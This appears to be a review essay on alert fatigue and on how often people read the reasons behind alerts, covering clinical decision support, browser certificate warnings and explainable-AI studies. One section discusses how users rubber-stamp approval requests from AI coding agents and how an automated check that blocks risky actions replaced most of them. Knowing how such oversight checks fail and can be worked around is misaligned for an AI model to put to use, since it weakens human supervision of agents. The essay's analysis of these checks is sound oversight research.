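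Viewing time fell as the number of alerts rose, but most of the drop came between 6 and 30 alerts, and the difference between 30 and 48 could be due to chance. Baysari and colleagues think the students learned that they could finish the task without spending time on the alerts. Practice could also explain the shorter times, as with Duke's blood pressure alert, and the students' accuracy did not fall.

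### Reminders in New York and Los Angeles

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. The clinicians received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening. The median clinician accepted about 19 percent of these, either by clicking "accept" or by opening the suggested orders. The clinicians also received 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies but accepted fewer than 1 percent of them, so any effect of workload, complexity or repetition on acceptance would have been hard to detect.

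Acceptance was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder a clinician received per visit. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20 percent of reminders when there are three per visit would accept 14 percent when there are four. The average number accepted per visit would fall from 0.6 to 0.56, despite the extra reminder.

The number of visits per year had no clear association with acceptance. Ancker and colleagues conclude that workload itself had no effect, but visits per year is a crude measure of workload. The records didn't include time pressure or interruptions, and a part-time clinician with few visits a year may still be rushed at every one.

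Ancker and colleagues found that about a quarter of the reminders in their study repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Acceptance fell by 10 percent for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats. The researchers used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because there were more than a million alerts, too many to review by hand.

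Low acceptance could itself cause some of the increase in reminders and repeats. If a clinician ignores a reminder about an overdue vaccine, the vaccine stays overdue and the reminder may return at the next visit. Clinicians also accepted reminders at nearly twice the rate for each additional drug warning per visit, which is hard to reconcile with overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as the number of drugs they take, explains this result.

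*Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) followed one passive alert at UCLA's health system for 41 months. The alert appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression, and did so at 55,649 visits. The 418 physicians could respond by adding a diagnosis, opening a link to guidance or ticking a statement, for example that treatment had begun.

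Murad and colleagues compared physicians who had seen more than 720 alerts in the previous 90 days with those who had seen fewer than 125, leaving out medication alerts. The odds of a response were 62 percent lower in the group with the most alerts. At that reduction, a physician who would otherwise respond at 40 percent of visits would respond at about 20 percent. Having three or more other alerts during the same visit had a smaller effect, lowering the odds by 22 percent.

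This is the best field evidence that alerts about other matters can reduce the response to an alert that hasn't changed. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of alert volume, because the number of other alerts per visit doubled in June 2019, well into the study, when physicians had already seen the depression alert many times. Some of the later decline could be due to that repetition.

There is less evidence about whether people take in what alerts say. Ancker and colleagues describe a randomized trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text, in which each additional message per week reduced recipients' odds of recalling a message's content by 41 percent. Someone with an even chance of remembering a message would have about a 37 percent chance after one more message per week. However, Ancker and colleagues also cite an influential review that found no relationship across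 studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden, and a later study with the same result.

### The same alert again

Repetition can reduce responses even when alerts are infrequent. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012) tracked how 178 physicians responded to an alert about patients who might join a clinical trial. According to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*, the physicians received 907 alerts in 36 weeks, about five each. The response rate started near 50 percent and fell by 2.7 percent every two weeks, but was still between 30 and 40 percent at the end. As with the Dutch stroke notification, the physicians may have lost interest or learned what the alert contained.

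Ancker and colleagues looked for the same decline in six newly introduced reminders and found it in only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65. They think this was probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. This result is a reason not to assume a gradual loss of interest, though six reminders are too few to rule it out.

Repeating an alert for the same patient is different from showing the same kind of alert for new patients. When clinicians in Ancker's study overrode a reminder, they also overrode 88 percent of its repeats for that patient, compared with 52 percent when they had accepted it the first time. This can happen without fatigue, because the reason for the first override may still apply. For example, a patient who refused a vaccine in October may well refuse it again in November.

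A familiar alert may still contain new information when the patient is new. In *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* (Biady, Lee and colleagues, 2024), 20 doctors and pharmacists looked at the 20 interaction alerts that appeared most often at an Australian hospital. A hospital doctor who routinely prescribed anti-nausea drugs reported clicking past warnings about heart rhythm almost daily, and wanted a way to silence an alert after seeing it five times. That would remove a nuisance but also hide the warning for the rare patient whose heart was already at risk.

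Different alerts can also repeat the same words. Participants complained that alerts used blanket statements about whole classes of drugs, and said this made them more likely to ignore the advice. They therefore learned to expect nothing specific from the wording, even when the pair of drugs was new. At the American children's hospital that recorded viewing times, staff spent a median of 7 seconds on alerts that recurred and 11 seconds on alerts that appeared once. People also dismiss common web browser errors faster than rare ones.

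### A measure of alert fatigue

Studies of alert fatigue seldom define it precisely enough to detect it. Ray and colleagues found such a definition in only one of the 22 systematic reviews they examined, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue. That definition cannot be used to test whether a large number of alerts causes fatigue, because it measures fatigue by counting alerts.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a statistically significant and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses. Researchers would first establish a baseline and account for other influences, such as seasonal changes in workload. An advantage of this measure is that a doctor who correctly overrides a false alert doesn't count as fatigued. Ray and colleagues say the measure still needs testing.

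Where most alerts are false, the measure would not fall much when a doctor stops reading them, because dismissing every alert is still usually right. In the example with 1,000 patients, a doctor who had judged every alert correctly and then began dismissing them all unread would score only 14 points lower, at 86 percent. Researchers could avoid this problem by tracking responses to true alerts separately, though collecting enough true alerts would take a long time.

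Ray and colleagues also suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. If people override every type at about the same high rate, fatigue is a plausible explanation, but if the rates differ, people may still be distinguishing between alerts, perhaps badly. The Catalan doctors accepted red and orange alerts at almost the same rate, so they would be worth studying more closely.

### Removing alerts

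If people stop reading alerts because too many are poor, removing the worst ones should make them pay more attention to the rest. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that retired alerts its staff routinely overrode or found irrelevant. The override rate among its pharmacists then fell from 93 to 86 percent.

The remaining alerts had a higher acceptance rate, but that could have happened without any pharmacist changing their behaviour. Suppose pharmacists override 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital then removes 500 that they always overrode. They now override 430 of the remaining 500, so the override rate falls from 93 to 86 percent, but they accept the same 70 alerts as before.

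The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health website, describes a hospital that refined 47 percent of its interaction alerts, partly by linking them to patients' laboratory results. Both alerts and overrides dropped by 40 percent. If these are counts, the override rate didn't change. For example, going from 900 overrides in 1,000 alerts to 540 in 600 would leave the rate at 90 percent. The change spared doctors many interruptions, which is a benefit, but these figures don't show that doctors took the remaining alerts more seriously. Two patient safety events also occurred during the study, with no earlier count for comparison.

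Another approach is to interrupt prescribers only for severe interactions and show milder ones passively or not at all. This reduces interruptions, but a severe interaction can still be a false alarm for a particular patient. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital's software classed as very severe. Prescribers overrode 88.2 percent of them. Half of the alerts were for one combination of two kinds of anticoagulant. The software produced false alerts because it checked too wide a time window and ignored patient details such as the QT interval.

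Pharmacists at the hospital reviewed some of the overrides and made a recommendation in only 3.2 percent of those cases, which suggests that most of the overrides were reasonable. The 88.2 percent override rate shows that a high severity threshold is not enough to keep acceptance high. Without a before-and-after comparison, it can't show whether hiding milder alerts would raise acceptance. Acceptance was higher, at 40 percent, with the pruned list in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, but there was no unpruned list to compare it with.

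These results all concern overrides or acceptance, so they do not show whether anyone read the remaining alerts more carefully. A hospital could test this by choosing a set of alerts to leave unchanged, then measuring how long clinicians view them, how often they open the rationales and how they respond, before and after it removes other alerts. Because the set stays the same, any change in these measures could not come from a different mix of alerts.

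### Approval requests in AI coding agents

AI coding agents, which write software on a user's instructions and can change files and run commands on the user's computer, raise the same problem. Before acting, an agent may show an approval request, a kind of interruptive alert that displays the proposed action and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code used to ask by default before every file change and every command.

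Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. That rate alone doesn't show that the requests went unread. If 97 percent of the proposed actions are harmless, a user who reads every word should approve 97 percent. Anthropic contrasts this with the plans that Claude presents for approval, 39 percent of which users reject. But users can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the gap could exist even if they read both equally closely.

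Anthropic got better evidence by planting requests with a known right answer. In a coding study, it replaced one ordinary request per tester with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The low figure suggests that most testers were not reading carefully, although some may have read the command and not cared because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own code. The decline is weaker evidence about the effect of volume. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start.

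Anthropic responded by removing most of the permission requests. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The check blocked 89 percent of the same planted commands. Before the change, 62 percent of users had already bypassed the permission system at some point or told it to stop asking about system commands.

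Surveys give a more favorable picture of how closely people read. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about approval requests. About 48 percent said they read the requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and 77 percent said they checked more closely when the agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. In the smaller sample of *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people said they read requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

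Approval requests can fail because they tell users too little, as well as because there are too many of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with AI agents. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. For example, a request to run a setup script may show only the script's name and not the harmful instructions inside it. A user who read that request carefully could still approve it, even if the agent made few requests.

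Users who skip approval requests may still be supervising the agent in ways that an approval log would not record. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 74 percent of practitioners said they reviewed the agent's changes manually. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent proceed without approving each step but interrupt it more often.

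### Tools with few alerts

Some tools' alerts go unread even when they are infrequent. Dutch doctors each saw the stroke-prevention notification about once every two days and rarely opened it, though other alerts may have tired them.

The UCLA data are more informative because they include physicians who saw few alerts, not counting medication alerts. The quarter of physicians with the fewest had seen under 125 in 90 days, or about two per working day. Murad and colleagues estimated that these physicians responded to the depression alert 38 percent of the time when no other alert competed with it during the visit. In some of the other cases, the physician may have treated the depression without clicking on anything, but having too many alerts to attend to is unlikely to explain most of the missing responses.

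Interviews with hospital staff point to causes that fewer alerts wouldn't fix. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a participant described dismissing an alert about a patient's resuscitation status because it appeared when they had opened the chart for a different purpose. Another participant reported no alert fatigue because the hospital's alerts were ineffective and staff had never come to rely on them.

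## Where the explanation appears on the screen

A tool can show its reason on the alert itself, behind a click or hover, on a separate page, or in a passive display such as an icon beside the patient's name. Placement affects how much effort it takes to reach the reason (t in the cost-benefit account). The largest study relevant to placement is of web browsers, which in 2013 showed some reasons openly and hid others behind links.

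### Browser warnings in 2013

When a browser opens a secure connection, it checks the website's certificate, a digital document used to verify the site's identity. The check can fail because an attacker is impersonating the site, or merely because the owner let the certificate expire. Browsers usually can't distinguish these cases, so they show a full-page warning and let the user decide whether to continue.

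In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used logs from Chrome and Firefox to count responses to 25.4 million security warnings, including 16.7 million certificate warnings in Chrome. Both browsers have changed their warnings since then, so the figures apply to old designs.

Chrome's certificate warning showed the specific error in its first paragraph and put more detail behind a button marked "Help me understand". Users clicked that button on 1.6 percent of the warnings. Firefox's first screen had the specific error only behind a "Technical Details" link, which nobody opened. The error also appeared in a second dialog, but users reached it only after clicking "I Understand the Risks" and then "Add Exception". Of those who saw the dialog, 3 percent clicked "View Certificate".

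Firefox recorded no openings of "Technical Details", which is surprising. Its sample had 10,976 certificate warnings, so Chrome's rate of 1.6 percent would have produced about 176 openings. The sample also came from people running pre-release versions of Firefox, who should be more curious about technical details than most. The counter may have been faulty, though a true rate close to zero would fit the other two figures.

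People did pay some attention to what they could see without clicking. In Firefox's second dialog, 21.3 percent of users unticked a box that would have stored the exception permanently, and 14.6 percent cancelled. Users were seven times as likely to untick the box as to open the certificate. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of visibility, because unticking the box did something useful and most people can't interpret a certificate.

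Of the Chrome users who clicked through a certificate warning, 47 percent did so within 1.5 seconds, which is enough time to read about six words. Of those who left the site instead, 47 percent did so within 3.5 seconds.

### Did the visible error change decisions?

Chrome users responded quite differently to different errors, while Firefox users in the second dialog hardly distinguished between them.

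| Error | Chrome users who clicked through | Firefox users who confirmed in the second dialog |
|---|---|---|
| Browser doesn't trust the certificate's issuer | 81.8% | 87.1% |
| Certificate belongs to another address | 62.8% | 80.3% |
| Certificate has expired | 57.4% | 80.7% |

Akhawe and Felt take this as a sign that Chrome users noticed the error because it was in the main text. They argue that if the pattern arose only because untrusted certificates are common on unimportant sites, where people click through anyway, Firefox users should have shown it too.

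That reply is weaker than it looks, because the Firefox users who saw the second dialog had already chosen to proceed, so its figures leave out the cautious users who left at the first screen. Suppose 100 people see a warning at their bank's site and 100 see one at a hobby forum, and 40 of the bank's visitors and 80 of the forum's continue past the first screen. If 85 percent of each group then confirm, the dialog's confirmation rate will be the same for both sites, although twice as many people reached the forum.

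The shares of each error support this concern. Untrusted issuers accounted for 56 percent of Chrome's warnings but appeared in 73 percent of Firefox's second dialogs, alone or with other errors. If users of both browsers encountered these errors equally often, Firefox users with an untrusted certificate were about twice as likely as others to reach the dialog. Firefox had not yet told them what the error was, so something else, perhaps the site itself, must have influenced them. The same influence could explain part of Chrome's pattern.

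Repeat visits could also explain part of the difference between the browsers. Firefox remembered a user's decision to accept a certificate, but Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who left one faulty site and visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 90 percent in Chrome and 50 percent in Firefox. Untrusted certificates tend to produce a warning every time, so repeat visits to a few favourite sites could have raised Chrome's rate for that error.

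Users also dismissed the most common error, an untrusted issuer, fastest. They clicked through about half of these warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for a wrong address and 2.7 seconds for an expired certificate. Akhawe and Felt attribute this to warning fatigue, but people returning to a familiar site would also click through quickly.

Some Chrome users probably read the error and acted on it. To find out how many, researchers would need to show the error to a random half of one browser's users and hide it from the rest.

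### Chrome's experiments with design

Google's researchers randomized other parts of the warning in August 2013, showing Chrome users one of seven designs. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, by Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, reports the results from 130,754 warnings. Users clicked through 67.9 percent of the standard Chrome warnings and 56.1 percent of those that copied Firefox's design.

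The Chrome warning printed the specific error and was less effective than the Firefox copy, which hid the technical details by default. The two also differed in wording, layout and default button, so this doesn't prove that hiding the error helped, but it does show that a visible reason can matter less than the rest of the design. Decoration hardly mattered. Removing the picture of a person from the Firefox copy left the rate at 55.9 percent, and adding a picture of a policeman to the Chrome warning left it at 68.9 percent.

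Users had to click twice to get past the Firefox copy, and 98 percent of those who made the first click also made the second. One more click evidently does little to stop people who want what is behind it, so the effort of clicking is less likely to be why 98 percent of Chrome users didn't click "Help me understand". It is more likely that they didn't expect the explanation to be worth having, so p was low.

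Google then redesigned the warning to improve understanding and adherence, the share of warned users who stay off the site. SecurityWeek reports that the designers removed technical terms from the main text and kept it short, because they would rather get part of the message across than none of it. They also made the "Back to safety" button stand out and moved the link for proceeding behind an "Advanced" button. Adherence rose from 31 to 58 percent in a controlled experiment and from 37 to 62 percent in ordinary use.

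According to eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings*, users hardly understood the new warning text better than the old, even though the new text was written for sixth-grade readers and the old text for eleventh-grade readers. *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015) acknowledges that the designers failed to produce a well-understood warning, and attributes the higher adherence to "opinionated design", which uses visual cues to promote the safe choice.

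In slides about the work, Felt lists adherence of 30.9, 32.1 and 58.3 percent for three versions and concludes that opinionated design "works where text fails". This implies that the second version had the new text without the new visual cues. If so, rewriting the text raised adherence by about one percentage point, which could be due to chance.

Some of the added adherence may have come from people who wanted to proceed but couldn't see how. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers were concerned users might not notice the "Advanced" button. Steering people who don't understand a warning is also riskier in medicine. It works well if the warning is usually right or obeying it does little harm, but many drug alerts are wrong for the particular patient, and a doctor who obeys one may withhold a useful treatment.

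Better placement would also leave other problems unsolved. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they met real warnings. They had many reasons for heeding or ignoring the warnings, depending on the situation, and no single failure, such as habit, dominated.

### Interruptive and passive displays

Browser makers had largely abandoned passive security displays by 2013. Akhawe and Felt describe an eye-tracking study in which none of 16 people looked at the lock icon or other signs of a secure connection while browsing normally. In another experiment, 60 people received emails linking to fake shopping sites. The sites fooled 90 percent of those who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, 45 percent of those who saw its interruptive warning and none of those who saw Firefox's interruptive warning. The difference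 between the two interruptive warnings shows how much design matters even when a warning blocks the page.

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a hospital trial that compared the two kinds of display using the same content. The trial used a model that estimates a patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. When a patient at one of Vanderbilt University Medical Center's neurology clinics had an estimated risk of at least 2 percent, the software randomly selected one of two displays for the clinician. In one group, an alert popped up at the start of the visit. In the other, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel, and hovering over them brought up the same alert.

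Clinicians chose to assess the patient's suicide risk at 121 of 289 visits with the pop-up (42 percent) and 12 of 307 visits with the side panel (4 percent). The tool recorded these decisions when clinicians clicked on the alert, and they could easily click just to clear the screen. Reviewers found a documented assessment for only 63 of the 121 pop-up visits. Counting only documented assessments, the difference is smaller but still large, at 22 percent of visits with the pop-up and 4 percent with the side panel.

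The 4 percent is oddly low, because the same clinics had documented assessments at 8 percent of visits by similar patients a year earlier. The trial may not have counted some assessments that clinicians made without touching the tool. The results also do not show how many clinicians hovered over the panel, read the alert and decided against an assessment. The results concern the whole alert rather than its reasons, but a clinician who never hovered could not have seen either.

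The pop-ups were also rare, as the 71 clinicians received 289 in six months, or about four each. The trial is good evidence that clinicians respond more to an interruption than to a label in a side panel when interruptions are rare. A hospital that turned every side panel into a pop-up shouldn't expect the same result.

Passive alerts are opened more often when they arrive somewhere that people have to clear. The audit-log study of primary care doctors in Massachusetts followed alerts sent to the doctors' electronic inboxes about older patients who had just left hospital. The doctors themselves opened 627 of the 799 alerts analysed, and staff or colleagues opened the rest. Doctors could ignore the Dutch stroke notification and rarely opened it, whereas an inbox message stays there until someone deals with it. Two doctors had also spent four months removing alerts that didn't seem useful.

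The drawback of the inbox was delay. Someone opened 59 percent of the alerts within a day, but 24 percent went unopened for more than two days. That delay may be acceptable for an alert about a blood test due next week, but a clinician would see a reason to change a prescription only after the patient had begun taking the drug.

The message's content still mattered. When the alert recommended a change of medication, doctors had looked at the patient's medication list or ordered a drug by the end of the day after opening it in 49 percent of cases (18 of 37), compared with 16 percent (95 of 593) when it only gave information.

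In a review of prescribing alerts, *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019) compared 15 systems that interrupted prescribers with pop-ups and 7 that used other methods. Prescribers followed an average of 39 percent of the advice from pop-ups and 62 percent of the advice delivered by other methods, which might seem to contradict the Vanderbilt trial.

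Four of the seven alternatives sent the alert to a pharmacist, two used mail or fax, and one waited for the prescriber to request a check. None used a passive icon on the prescriber's screen. A pharmacist can discard false alarms and explain the rest in person, so prescribers in those studies received better advice as well as fewer interruptions. The review therefore supports using a pharmacist as a filter more than it supports passive displays.

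Hussain and colleagues also found that the way researchers count acceptance can make one placement look better than another. Some count only clicks inside the alert, while others also search the record for later changes. In three studies that used both methods, acceptance was 26, 40 and 18 percent by clicks, and 41, 66 and 47 percent with later changes included. The higher figures may credit the alert with changes that doctors would have made anyway, but counting clicks alone misses a doctor who closes the alert and later lowers the dose because of it.

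A doctor who has closed an alert may no longer be able to see the reason for it. Hussain and colleagues found only one system that let users close an alert and bring it back later, so that they didn't have to memorize it. The Vanderbilt pop-up also allowed this, because the label stayed in the side panel after the clinician closed the alert.

### Moving the reason onto the alert

One trial in that review, with 1,029 outpatient doctors, tested alerts about drug combinations that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. Half of the doctors saw the usual warning. For the other half, the alert also showed the patient's latest potassium result and a measure of kidney function.

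The extra information did not make doctors more careful with high-risk patients. They followed 15.3 percent of the alerts that included it and 16.8 percent of those that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. For patients at normal risk, they followed 14.6 percent of alerts with the information and 18.6 percent without it. Some doctors may have seen a normal potassium level and sensibly overridden the alert, in which case showing the results was useful even though it reduced acceptance. The lack of any increase for high-risk patients is harder to justify, although some doctors may already have known the results and planned to monitor the patient.

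A more recent trial found a clear change in behaviour, but its alerts did more than state a reason. Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, randomized 60 American primary care practices with 371 clinicians. Both groups received an emailed link to a short course on three kinds of unnecessary care for older people. In the intervention group, pop-ups also repeated some of the course's points when a clinician placed a relevant order.

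The alert for urine tests, for example, listed false positives, needless antibiotics and possible side effects. The alert for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood test for prostate cancer, showed clinicians a message that most of their colleagues rarely or never ordered it for men over 75. Clinicians who went ahead with either test also saw a prompt to type a reason.

| Measure, per 100 eligible patients a year | With alerts | Course only | Adjusted difference in change |
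|---|---|---|---|
| PSA tests in men aged 76 or over | 32.0 → 28.5 | 28.2 → 32.4 | −8.7 |
| Urine tests without a recorded indication in women aged 65 or over | 33.7 → 24.2 | 27.3 → 24.9 | −5.5 |
| Overtreated diabetes in patients aged 75 or over | 20.0 → 16.7 | 15.9 → 15.9 | −1.4 |

The control group had access to the same medical facts on a separate page, so those facts alone can't explain the difference. Where and when clinicians saw the facts may have mattered, but so may the comparison with colleagues, the request for a reason or the mere presence of a pop-up. The trial didn't test these separately.

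Persell and colleagues contrast their alerts with those in an earlier trial, where interrupting clinicians with bare recommendations didn't significantly reduce unnecessary care. This contrast is some evidence for stating harms, norms or both in alerts. But they also cite a study of veterans' clinics in Los Angeles in which a simple recommendation against PSA testing was followed by a significant fall in testing. That study was not randomized, so it is weaker evidence than the earlier trial.

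The effect on PSA testing did not last after the health system switched the alerts off, according to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025). After eighteen months of reminders, clinicians apparently still needed them for PSA testing. The improvement in urine testing persisted, so a reason may need to stay on the screen for some decisions but not others.

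### Asking for a typed reason

Persell's team let clinicians leave the justification box empty, but the patient's chart would then display "No justification given" under the heading "Testing Justification". The idea was that people think harder about a decision when colleagues may read their reasons for it.

The diabetes alert had no such prompt and had the smallest effect of the three. The prompt may not explain the difference, because declining to order a test is also much simpler than changing an established treatment. A fair comparison would require showing clinicians the same PSA alert with and without the prompt.

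The prompt could also have improved the urine test figures without preventing many tests. The measure counted tests with no recorded indication, so a clinician could have improved the score by ordering the same test and recording a symptom. Across all women aged 65 or over who had visited a clinician, the number who had a urinalysis fell by only 1.0 per 100 relative to the control group. Persell and colleagues acknowledge that better documentation may explain part of the result.

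Requiring a reason has a poor record elsewhere. Hussain and colleagues found no evidence that it raised acceptance of prescribing alerts. The Dutch stroke tool collected one usable reason out of five, and prescribers at the Harvard-affiliated practices often chose "other" and left the box blank. In those systems, giving a reason was mainly a step doctors had to complete to reach the next screen. The prompts in Persell's trial put the reason where colleagues would see it, which may be why they worked better, but no trial has separated the effect of requiring a reason from the effect of showing it to colleagues.

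*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, a 2026 trial protocol, applies the method to opioid prescribing. A machine learning model identifies patients at elevated risk of an overdose. For these patients, a request for justification appears if a clinician starts a new opioid, orders a high dose or combines an opioid with a benzodiazepine, a sedative. The trial will test the method on decisions with much more at stake than ordering a routine urine test.

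Typed reasons can be useful even if they change no decisions. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* points out that designers can learn from free-text comments when an alert appears at the wrong moment or goes to the wrong person. This is a reason to offer a comment box but not to require everyone to fill it in.

### Visible text and clutter

Showing the reason in the alert itself saves a click for users who want it but adds text to the screen for everyone else. Users interviewed for *Evaluating users' experiences of electronic prescribing systems in relation to patient safety* already found their screens too "busy" and thought this put patients at risk.

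An invented example shows the tradeoff between getting an explanation read and saving staff time. Suppose an alert appears 1,000 times, and its 60-word explanation takes 15 seconds to read. Behind a link that 2 percent of users open, the explanation gets 20 readings, which take five minutes in total. Printed on the alert, it might get 200 readings, which take 50 minutes. If the other 800 users each need an extra second to find the buttons, that adds 13 minutes. If one reading in 50 changes a decision, the printed version changes four decisions instead of 0.4, and each additional change takes about 16 extra minutes of staff time.

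That is worthwhile if the changed decision prevents a serious bleed, but not if it corrects a billing code. The estimate also overstates the benefit of printed text, because the few people who would have clicked are probably those with the most to gain from reading. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* similarly proposes that interruptions be proportional to how critical the problem is and to what the clinician is busy with.

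Hospital alerts can show a short reason and keep the mechanism and references behind a link for the few clinicians who want them. Clinicians close most alerts in under three seconds, which leaves time to read about 12 words. "Kidney function has halved since May; this dose may cause bleeding" takes 11 and tells the doctor something specific about the patient. Chrome's designers also shortened the main text of a warning and moved the technical details, but users still didn't understand the threat much better.

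## Reasons for not opening explanations when time is not short

A doctor who expects to learn nothing from an explanation will leave it closed even when there is time to read it. There were some hints of this in the TREWS interviews, but those clinicians were also busy. People who had time to read are a better test.

### Students who never opened the explanation

In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2021) studied a program that teaches university students an algorithm for solving constraint problems, puzzles in which the values of all the variables must satisfy a set of rules. The software compares how a student uses its tools with the habits of earlier students who learned a lot or a little. If the student seems to be learning poorly, the software shows a hint, such as advice to use the reset button less. A button under the hint opens an explanation, up to six pages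 long, of why and how the software chose that hint.

The researchers showed students the button and told them it was optional. Of the 30 students who had the button and received hints, 24 pressed it at least once. Those 24 opened the explanation for an average of 75 percent of their hints. Across all 30, the average was 60 percent, twelve times the open rate of the Dutch stroke tool. The students had no patients waiting and saw only a few hints each. They had also come to learn, which is one of the reasons Gregor and Benbasat give for wanting an explanation.

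The other six explained in writing why they had never pressed the button. Three said the hint was clear enough without an explanation. The other three had not wanted the hint. One didn't need it to finish the task, one preferred to "just skip and continue my job", and one had found the hint useless and expected the same of the explanation. Nobody complained of too little time, although a student who wants to skip and continue may be in a hurry. A clearer explanation would have made no difference to the three who rejected the hint unless the hints improved too.

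Six people received between one and three hints each. The students in the study had chosen to spend up to three hours on a computer science exercise. Those who scored higher on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort, spent longer looking at the explanations.

Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, recruited only students with low scores for need for cognition and conscientiousness. Of 16 students who had an optional explanation button, seven (44 percent) pressed it. Among the nine who didn't, four saw no need for an explanation, two didn't want to be distracted from the problem, and three hadn't noticed the button. Those three had neither run out of time nor decided against reading, but a log would have recorded all nine students in the same way.

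### An instruction hidden in an explanation

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on whether people read explanations. The evidence was partly accidental, because the researchers had planned to compare ways of presenting explanations and had assumed that people would read them all.

Participants in an online study looked at data on 15 university students, such as grades and tuition debts, and predicted who would drop out. For each student, they made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The suggestion was correct for 11 of the 15 students. Depending on the group, it came with no explanation, or with highlighting, a bar chart or a text showing which data had mattered most. The analysis covered 283 people.

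In the second round of the study, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one of the explanations. That answer contradicted both the data and the AI's suggestion. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check in the questionnaire, 87 percent failed this one.

The 87 percent result is good evidence that most people don't read every explanation in full, but it can't be used to estimate how many explanations they read. The instruction was in the easiest task, where every participant's first choice was correct and the AI agreed with it, so there was little reason to read on. Some people may also have read the instruction and refused to enter an answer they knew was wrong.

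Final choices made in under 2 seconds were correct 75 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those that took more than 20 seconds. This was evidence against Spillner and colleagues' first suspicion that the participants weren't taking the work seriously.

This comparison is biased against participants who took longer, because people answer easy questions faster and the fast answers include those of participants who had no explanation to read. The figures do show that someone can close an explanation within seconds and still be trying to get the answer right, but the slow answers might have been worse without the reading.

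The explanations may also have seemed unnecessary because they pointed to items in a table that the participant had just studied. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that in many experiments, checking an AI's answer through its explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task alone. A participant who had already done the task would gain little by going over the same data again.

Laboratory tasks like this have limits. The participants were not experts in student support, no student's future depended on their answers, and people paid to do online studies have a reason to finish quickly. Spillner and colleagues also chose their analysis after seeing the surprising result, so it is better at suggesting explanations than confirming them.

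### When the tool disagrees

Participants in the same experiment took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one as when it disagreed. This fits the idea that people look for reasons when advice surprises them, but the time also halved for people who had no explanation on the screen. Participants must have spent some of the extra time after a disagreement reconsidering their answer.

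The model's estimates help separate the two. A participant who takes 4 seconds without an explanation when the AI disagrees would take about 2 seconds when it agrees. With a text explanation, the same person would take about 16 seconds when the AI disagrees and 9 when it agrees. The text therefore adds about 12 seconds when the AI disagrees and 7 when it agrees, so people probably read more when the AI contradicted them but still spent some time on explanations they had less use for.

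Clinicians also say they have less need for an explanation when the tool agrees with them. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one participant said they might click to find out why the tool rated a patient as high risk if their own estimate was lower. If the two matched, "I don't know that I would click to have a better explanation." *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interview studies, likewise reports that people consider explanations crucial particularly when the AI's result differs from the clinician's judgment.

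In real use, however, doctors rarely opened the Dutch stroke notification, even though it flagged departures from the guideline and so nearly always challenged what they were doing. Disagreement probably prompts people to look only when it is unexpected, and doctors who regularly see such notifications come to expect them.

### How familiarity replaces explanation

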